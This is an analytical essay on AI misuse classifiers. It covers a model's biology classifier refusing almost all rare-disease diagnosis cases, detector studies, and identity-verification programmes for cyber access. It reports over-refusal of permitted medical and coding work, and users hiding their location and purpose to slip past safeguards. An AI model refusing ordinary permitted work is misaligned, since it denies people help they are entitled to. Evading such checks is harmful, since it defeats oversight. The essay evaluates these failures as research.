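Each RareBench question lists a patient's symptoms, and the model has to name the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases under the standard prompt, which described the model as helping a specialist physician. Okonkwo and colleagues then sent the refused cases again with a neutral prompt that didn't mention the physician, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

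The 104 new answers suggest that the professional framing had made some refusals slightly more likely, as claims of authorisation seemed to do in the cyber-defence competition. But the researchers didn't resend the original prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the new wording from chance variation between attempts.

The paper concludes from the pattern of refusals that the type of disease was the strongest signal. RareBench combines four collections of cases. The paper presents the refusal rates below as results from the original prompt.

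| Collection | Cases | Refused | Implied number answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 54 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 42 |

These figures match the results for the neutral prompt. The case numbers add up to 1,115, the number of cases the researchers sent again, and the rates imply 1,011 refusals, exactly the total for that prompt. The figures can't be for the original prompt, because Fable 5 failed to refuse only seven cases under it and so can't have answered 42 from HMS.

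Refusals in the original run therefore varied too little for the type of disease to explain much. Even if all seven exceptions were HMS cases, at least 92 per cent of the HMS cases were refused. The table shows which cases were answered after the prompt changed, and those differences are large. The RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed were mostly severe inherited disorders of metabolism in children, while the answered HMS cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults.

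Differences in wording, rather than the diseases themselves, may explain the pattern. The collections come from different sources, which may describe symptoms differently, and lists for metabolic disorders probably contain more biochemical terms than lists for autoimmune ones. Fable 5 was also inconsistent within one disease, answering two of LIRICAL's three cases of Marfan syndrome (a connective tissue disorder) and refusing the third.

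Okonkwo and colleagues were also too quick to rule out other explanations. They compared cases that included a symptom code for early death with cases that didn't, found refusal rates of 100 and 98.6 per cent, and rejected the idea that such codes mattered. These rates do come from the original run, in which all seven exceptions were among the 501 cases without a code. If the seven had been drawn at random from all 1,122 cases, the chance of none of them having a code would have been about 0.4 per cent. However, the codes were common in RAMEDIS, so the data can't separate their effect from that of the collection.

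### Deliberate breadth

The refused questions didn't resemble the dangerous work that Anthropic had given as the reason for its biology classifier. Okonkwo and colleagues thought the classifier might be blocking material far outside its stated purpose, or Fable 5 might have another safeguard that Anthropic hadn't described. They couldn't tell from outside which explanation was right.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them so that it could release the model earlier to users outside biology. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

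Under Anthropic's launch policy, most of the refusals of exam questions were correct. If Anthropic counted physiology and pharmacology as biology, the classifier's mistakes were the 70 per cent of Step 1 questions that Fable 5 answered. The same records therefore give a high false positive rate if we use a medical student's idea of harm, but a high miss rate if we use Anthropic's policy. Neither rate measures how well the classifier separated dangerous biology from the rest.

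The classifier applied its broad rule unevenly. It blocked nearly all of RareBench but only a fifth of PubMedQA, and it treated the Marfan cases differently. The rule's breadth alone doesn't explain these differences. The cause could be poor coverage of some subjects in the classifier's training data, or a threshold set where many scores cluster, so that small differences in wording would decide the result.

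### What later versions changed

For the August update, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing the harmless uses in detail. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

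Anthropic still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it considers dual-use, and says that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When the classifier blocks a request, the newer Claude Opus 5 now answers it. Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to illustrate the difficulty. Scientists had to isolate toxic components of snake venom to develop the drug, so an early request for help could have looked like research on a poison.

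The 85 per cent figure is the fall in all biology fallbacks, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The update also changed both the rules and the training data. The old classifier may have applied its broad rules accurately, in which case the new rules account for most of the improvement. If it also wrongly flagged harmless biology that those rules allowed, some of the improvement came from the new data.

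The change in cybersecurity was smaller. The June retraining had made the classifier stricter. According to the September system card for Fable 5.1, the new model would block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5 but would let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Anthropic already did with Opus 5. The classifier therefore no longer has to distinguish between flaws in source code that are easy to find and those that are hard to find.

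Anthropic has also tried to help defenders without relying on a classifier to assess their requests. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes services that return only a particular kind of result, such as a fix for a flaw or a security alert, which gives malicious users less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. Security professionals can separately apply for verified access with fewer restrictions.

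### Researchers whose purpose remained unknown

Even human investigators sometimes can't determine the right label. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several users whose work looked close to research on biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* summarises the cases from a New York Times report.

In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal for research on genetically modified chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can have legitimate aims, and Anthropic couldn't determine whether the people involved meant well. Other evidence came from how users reached Claude. One user in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service had connected through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found requests coming through a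 platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. Some users had hidden the purpose of their work to avoid setting off the safeguards.

Anthropic closed the accounts because of the combination of sensitive research and concealment. Detecting the concealment required information about the user that a classifier reading only the grant proposal would not have had. Even with that information, an investigator didn't learn what the work was for.

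Concealment is also ambiguous evidence of intent. A scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude at all, whatever their research is about. If a broad classifier blocks ordinary virology, legitimate virologists have a reason to describe their work more vaguely. A vague description therefore becomes weaker evidence of harmful intent as the classifier raises more false alarms.

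These cases can't be classified as either correct flags or false alarms. Counting every closed account as a correct flag would make the false positive rate look lower, but almost no cases would remain if only proven weapons work counted.

### Harm that never appears in the records

Complaints and fallback counts are also biased. People rarely write to a newspaper about a useful answer, so complaints can't provide an error rate. People whom the classifier blocks repeatedly may stop asking technical questions, which would reduce the number of fallbacks even if the classifier hadn't improved. Okonkwo and colleagues avoided these biases by sending a fixed set of exam questions, but those are much tidier than what a working doctor or biologist would type.

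Missed harm is a worse problem because it looks like an ordinary conversation in the operator's records. Users who are wrongly blocked see a notice and can complain, but those who get dangerous help have good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic noticed the cases it disclosed partly because the users had concealed something. Someone who asked the same questions openly, from a supported country and an ordinary account, might never have attracted attention.

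An operator could have specialists read a random sample of the conversations that the detector passed, but harm is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. In the earlier illustration, the detector caught 9 of the 10 harmful requests in every 100,000, so the specialists would have to read about a million passed requests to find ten misses. If they read 10,000 and found none, there could still be up to 30 misses in every 100,000 requests, at 95 per cent confidence. Since the detector caught 9 in the same number of requests, its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 77 per cent.

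Reading the conversations that scored just below the threshold would find misses faster, but not the ones that scored much lower. If a detector doesn't recognise a chemical's trade name, for example, it may give a dangerous request the same low score as a question about cooking.

Running two detectors on the same traffic gives another estimate. Suppose one catches 40 harmful conversations and the other catches 30, with 20 caught by both. The second has caught half of what the first caught. If their errors are independent, it has also caught half of all the harmful conversations, so there were 60 in total and both detectors missed 10. But two detectors trained on similar general text are likely to miss the same technical requests. Both would then have missed more than 10, and the estimate would be furthest off in chemistry or biology if both detectors handled those subjects worst.

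## Repairs as tests of the causes

Developers have tried to repair harm detectors by training them on text from the relevant field, switching to more capable general models, supplying written rules and checking who the user is. If a repair removes errors, that is evidence for the cause it addresses, as long as nothing else changed at the same time. Something else usually did change, but the results still help to separate the causes because each repair leaves different errors.

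### Separate detectors for separate fields

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that a single guardrail model has difficulty learning many kinds of harm at once, because each kind needs its own boundary between harmful and harmless. Their system, RouteGuard, uses a router, itself a guardrail model, to predict the fields in which a conversation might be harmful. Specialised detectors for those fields then check the conversation, and the system combines the harm categories they report. If the router predicts no field, the system passes the text without further checks.

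The five fields are AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Chemistry and biology have no detector of their own, and weapons come under physical harm.

Mo and colleagues took 32,460 conversations from nine existing collections and relabelled them under 15 harm categories. Three language models agreed on the labels for 20,133, and trained annotators, most of them graduates, decided the rest. The researchers retrained several existing guardrail models on the same data as RouteGuard, then tested all of them on unused texts from the same sources and on two collections kept out of training.

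The table gives F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for classifying text as harmful or harmless and for naming the right harm category.

| Detector | Harm, familiar sources | Category, familiar sources | Harm, new sources | Category, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), as released | 80.2 | 26.6 | not given | not given |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), retrained | 91.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), retrained | 90.5 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 28.9 |
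| RouteGuard (8B router) | 91.5 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 30.4 |

On familiar sources, retraining raised Qwen3Guard's F1 for harm by 11 points, and splitting the work between specialised detectors added almost nothing. Much of the gain in naming categories must come from learning the new list, which the released model had not been trained on.

The retrained Qwen3Guard did far worse on the new sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Harmful texts are rarer in ToxicChat, which lowers F1, but Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1 on the same texts, so the base rate can't explain the whole drop. Without scores for the released models on these sources, we can't tell whether retraining helped or hurt.

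In cybersecurity, a specialised detector with 0.6 billion parameters had an F1 of 83.7, against 80.6 for a single detector of the same size trained on everything. This is weak evidence that specialisation helps. The "cyber" detector also covers copyright and confidential information, so its score is an average over three categories. The scores by field also can't come from the same calculation as the overall ones, because the single 8B model's field scores would imply an overall category F1 of at least 73, but the paper gives 70.5. The researchers calculated category scores on harmful texts only, so the overall category figures don't measure false alarms.

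Making the cyber detector 13 times larger didn't improve it. The larger model presumably contains more information about computers, so missing knowledge probably didn't cause its errors on the test texts, which come mostly from general safety collections. But a larger router raised RouteGuard's category F1 from 67.8 to 71.0.

Mo and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from specialisation or just from having five detectors. They trained five detectors that each covered every category and differed only in their random starting points. Combining two of these slightly beat the specialised detectors on category F1 when the router was small, but the specialised detectors did better with a larger router.

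### A few dozen examples from the field

The study of high-stakes probes gives clearer evidence about what field data adds. McKenzie and colleagues first trained their probes on about 8,000 texts that GPT-4o wrote. The best probe design had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six test sets, compared with 0.929 (0.970 in another table of the paper) for Llama 3.3 70B used as a prompted classifier.

The researchers then trained the probes further on up to 256 labelled samples from the setting where each probe would be used. Two of the four settings were medical (doctors' reports and conversations between doctors and patients). As few as 32 samples improved the probes markedly, and with more samples they outperformed the prompted Llama model. The synthetic texts still helped with 256 real samples, though they mattered less.

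A misplaced threshold can't explain this gain, because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the texts. New medical knowledge can't explain it either, because the probe uses activations from Llama, a separate model that didn't change during the training. The extra samples trained the probe to pick out the relevant parts of Llama's existing knowledge. A detector can therefore do badly on specialist text even when the underlying model contains the knowledge it needs.

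The study didn't include chemistry or cybersecurity, and its labels were for high stakes, not harm. GPT-4o labelled both the extra samples and the test sets, so some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o judges medical reports. However, the researchers' own labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 87 per cent of a sample and with one another's on only 78 per cent. The researchers gave the extra samples only to the probes, so a fine-tuned language model might have gained as much from them.

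One hand-written example directly tests whether vocabulary causes errors. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The training data made relying on individual words easy to learn, since a program that only counted words could classify 88.9 per cent of the texts correctly. The example is one everyday sentence, so it shows that a single word can cause an error, but not how often a term such as "toxin" would do so.

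Retraining ExpGuard without its specialist training examples lowered its F1 on specialist requests by eight points, which fits the same pattern. In all three studies, labelled text helped most when the test data came from the same source as the training data.

### More capable general models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argue for general capability in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. The title refers to the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specially designed ones. They asked six general models to classify requests as harmful or benign, and compared them with five commercial or open-source products and with Llama Guard 4. They ran the tests in January and February 2025, so all the general models are now old.

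Their test set has 990 plainly worded requests, a third of them harmful, a third borderline and a third harmless. The table shows the share of harmful requests that nine of the detectors caught in three of the 11 categories. Each percentage is based on about 30 requests. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Detector | Malware and hacking | Weapons | Expert advice |
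|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 100% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0% | 100% | 3.3% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions) | 93.3% | 100% | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 90.0% | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| LangKit | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all categories, GPT-4 caught about 87 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless ones, for a J of about 0.85. The paper's summary table seems to have its columns for plain and disguised requests swapped, since it lists LLM Guard as catching 79.9 per cent of plain requests. A swap would barely affect GPT-4's results, because its two figures are 86.8 and 86.6 per cent.

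The zero scores are weak evidence about the detectors' expert knowledge. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard, as tested, look for attempts to override a model's instructions. Even a perfect detector of that kind would let through a plain question about a weapon, because the question contains no such attempt. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's blog post, replies that a filter in real use has to handle many kinds of threat, and that developers should state what their products cover. This is good advice for a company choosing a product, but a detector's narrow scope is still not evidence that it lacks expert knowledge.

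Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison, because Meta built it to judge content. It caught 21 of the 30 weapons requests and GPT-4 caught all of them, a gap too large to be due to chance. Llama Guard 4's threshold could still explain the gap. The paper gives no false positive rate for it, and the blog post acknowledges that developers may set their products to flag little content. Llama Guard 4 also did better on weapons and malware than its average of about 63 per cent across all categories, so it wasn't especially weak on technical subjects.

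These requests needed little expertise. The blog post's example is "How to create a bomb?" Two AI safety specialists had to agree that each request was harmful, which removed the doubtful ones. GPT-4 also did the first classification, though the team kept a separate set of requests for testing it. GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5 per cent isn't broken down by subject, so it may not hold for questions from working chemists.

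The newer tests on Gemini used harder cases and had a different result. A probe trained on security specialists' labels was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro at separating attacks from harmless requests that resemble them. General capability seems to be enough for blatant requests, but specialists' labels still help with requests that resemble legitimate work.

The general models show a different weakness in the expert-advice column, where Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard beat all of them, including the most capable. The category presumably covers tailored advice that a qualified person should give, such as a diagnosis. Asking for a diagnosis isn't harmful in the ordinary sense. It counts as harmful only if the operator has a rule against it, and the researchers gave the general models no such rule.

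### Written rules

Some detectors, such as OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-safeguard, receive the operator's rules each time they run. The operator writes a policy that defines what to flag, usually with examples of text that should and shouldn't be flagged, and sends it with the text to be checked. The model reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

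Anthropic's constitutional classifiers use written rules earlier, during training. A language model generates examples from the rules, and Anthropic fine-tunes the classifier on them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that the classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 per cent and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. New rules require new examples and more training, as in Anthropic's August update of its biology classifier.

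Supplying a policy at run time is a useful test because it doesn't change the model. If a detector flags a vaccine question only because its definition of harm is broader than the operator's, a better policy should fix the error, but the error should remain if the detector can't interpret the question. The operator could add facts to the policy, such as the formal names of banned substances, but would then supply the missing knowledge as well as the rule.

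Existing results from technical fields don't isolate the effect of the rules. GPT-5 with a detailed policy judged the SOSBench answers far better than WildGuard did, but the two models differ in size, training and rules, and Llama Guard, which didn't have the policy, came close to GPT-5. The Gemini study changed only the instructions, and its results suggest that rewording a general instruction mainly makes a detector stricter or more lenient. A policy written by specialists, with worked examples from the field, might do more than change how strict the detector is.

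Even a perfect policy can't tell the detector whether the owner of a system has permitted a test.

### Checking who the user is

AI companies have started to collect some of that missing information. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company reorganised in October 2026, has three levels and gives approved security professionals access to its models with fewer blocks on cybersecurity requests.

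| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to incidents, confirming software flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

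Individuals need a paid plan and government photo identification, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show, for instance, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Firms without such proof need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with qualifications in offensive security, public information about their services and a document from recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation at the highest access level.

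Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Likewise, according to an earlier version of the programme's page, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, defenders could apply to unblock high-risk dual-use work but not prohibited work.

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), the company planned in April to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users faced fewer safeguards when working on security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research. Some could also apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse security work less often.

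OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists what a reviewer may ask applicants about, including their security skills and the defensive work they want to do. Approval isn't automatic. The programme is now part of a larger one called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, approved users of its coding app can turn on reduced refusals for a request, and programmers using one recent model get the standard safeguards if they leave out the corresponding setting.

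The same verified person can therefore send the same request twice and get different treatment. In this design, a user's identity determines which safeguards apply, and a detector doesn't weigh it as evidence alongside the text. A verified account is also harder to fake than a claim of authorisation in the request.

### What approval changes

OpenAI has published some figures on the effect, giving the share of a set of security requests that each option carried out. TechRadar reported these figures in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* but could not verify them.

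| Option | Requests carried out |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue (approved defenders) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red (approved testers) | 95.0% |

Approval for the Blue level made almost no difference on these requests. Nearly all of the change came with models that OpenAI had trained for security work and made available only to approved users. The requests are hardly typical of defenders' work, although TechRadar describes them that way, because the standard model refuses more than 98 per cent of them. Students in the cyber-defence competition were refused about 12 per cent of the time, with older models. OpenAI probably chose high-risk, dual-use requests, which the Blue level may not be meant to cover.

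The figures also measure only willingness to help. They don't include malicious requests, so neither a miss rate nor J can be calculated from them. GPT-5.6-Cyber might be just as helpful to a criminal who had taken over an approved account. Attackers and defenders are now separated mainly by the identity check, so a stolen account becomes a serious kind of miss. This would explain why OpenAI tightened the login rules for individuals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* dates the new requirement from 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing users until 1 October.

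Anthropic publishes no comparable figures, but it warns approved users that its safeguards will still block some permitted work while it reduces false positives. Not knowing who the user is can't have caused those errors, since Anthropic has already identified these users. Either the classifier can't tell which level a request belongs to, or it misreads the request.

The safeguards send some people to the verification programme who don't seem to need it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude about new options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The safeguards blocked the request and directed him to the verification form, although Anthropic says that everyday secure development doesn't require verification. If his request was as ordinary as it sounds,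 the classifier misclassified the text, and proving his identity would only have worked around the error.

### Fairness and privacy

Verification is easiest for people with an employer, a certificate and a paid account. Someone learning penetration testing on their own can't get Red Team Access, however honest they are. Anthropic can also turn down a defender because of their employer. It considers the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

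Access can also depend on the software a person uses. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that blocks had made Claude Opus 4.8 almost unusable in Cursor. Anthropic's form directed the developer to apply through Cursor, which replied that it would offer verification to its enterprise customers first. Anthropic's programme now accepts applications through other companies' tools if those companies support it.

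The companies reply that they want to reach small defenders too. Anthropic offers Defense Access to individuals. Help Net Security lists objective criteria and access for legitimate users "of all sizes" among OpenAI's principles. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. A subsidy helps a hospital that can't afford the tools, but not someone who can't pass the review. OpenAI's criteria include how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security field, which a student would find hard to show.

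The privacy objection concerns what users have to hand over, including identity documents. Anthropic also normally requires that it keep the data of everyone in the programme, and a security team's requests may describe weaknesses the team hasn't fixed yet. Anthropic says it needs the records to detect misuse. Under an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, organisations whose contracts barred Anthropic from storing their data weren't eligible. Those with an exemption for its most capable models can now join for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control. OpenAI may also limit its more permissive models where it can't see who is using them or why.

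The two sides' demands partly conflict, because a company that stores nothing has to rely on its initial check and can't notice if an approved user later turns to attacks.

Verification will probably work less well in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that they have this permission before each test. Nobody can give similar permission for work on a pathogen that could spread to everyone. Credentials are also weaker evidence of a biologist's purpose. Some of the researchers whom Anthropic cut off in September had links to real institutions, and the company still couldn't determine what their work was for. Anthropic's programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help a virologist whom the biology classifier blocks.

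### Where the approaches disagree

Mo and colleagues found that specialised detectors did slightly better than single ones, while Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models did much better than specialised products. These results don't contradict each other, because Mo and colleagues never tested a large general model as a prompted classifier, and Mariaccia and colleagues never trained one on text from the field. Both teams could accept a large general model with specialist training, and the blog post recommends constitutional classifiers, which are general models with extra training on a set of rules.

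They do disagree about whether one model can learn all the boundaries. Mo and colleagues think that different kinds of harm interfere with one another in a single model, but their results suggest that the interference is small, at least for deciding whether a text is harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues expect general progress to make special supervision systems unnecessary eventually. The Gemini results suggest that this had not yet happened for security work, although Gemini 2.5 is no longer current and a newer model might close the gap.

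The repairs also differ in cost. According to the blog post, accuracy should matter more than expense in critical applications. But an operator who has to check every message may have to use a probe or a small guardrail model, the detectors that most need field data.

Verified access depends on a different claim, that some requests can't be classified correctly until the detector's operator knows who is asking. But many of the requests reported as false alarms, such as those about secure code and cancer misinformation, would be harmless no matter who sent them. If operators respond to complaints about these false alarms by offering verification, they have less reason to fix the detector.

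How much each approach could achieve depends on how many errors are of each kind. An operator could measure this by having specialists label a sample of flagged requests twice, first from the text alone and then with the account information. If the label changes, the detector lacked context. The detector should have passed a request without knowing who the user was if the specialists could tell from the text that it was harmless and the operator's rules allowed it.
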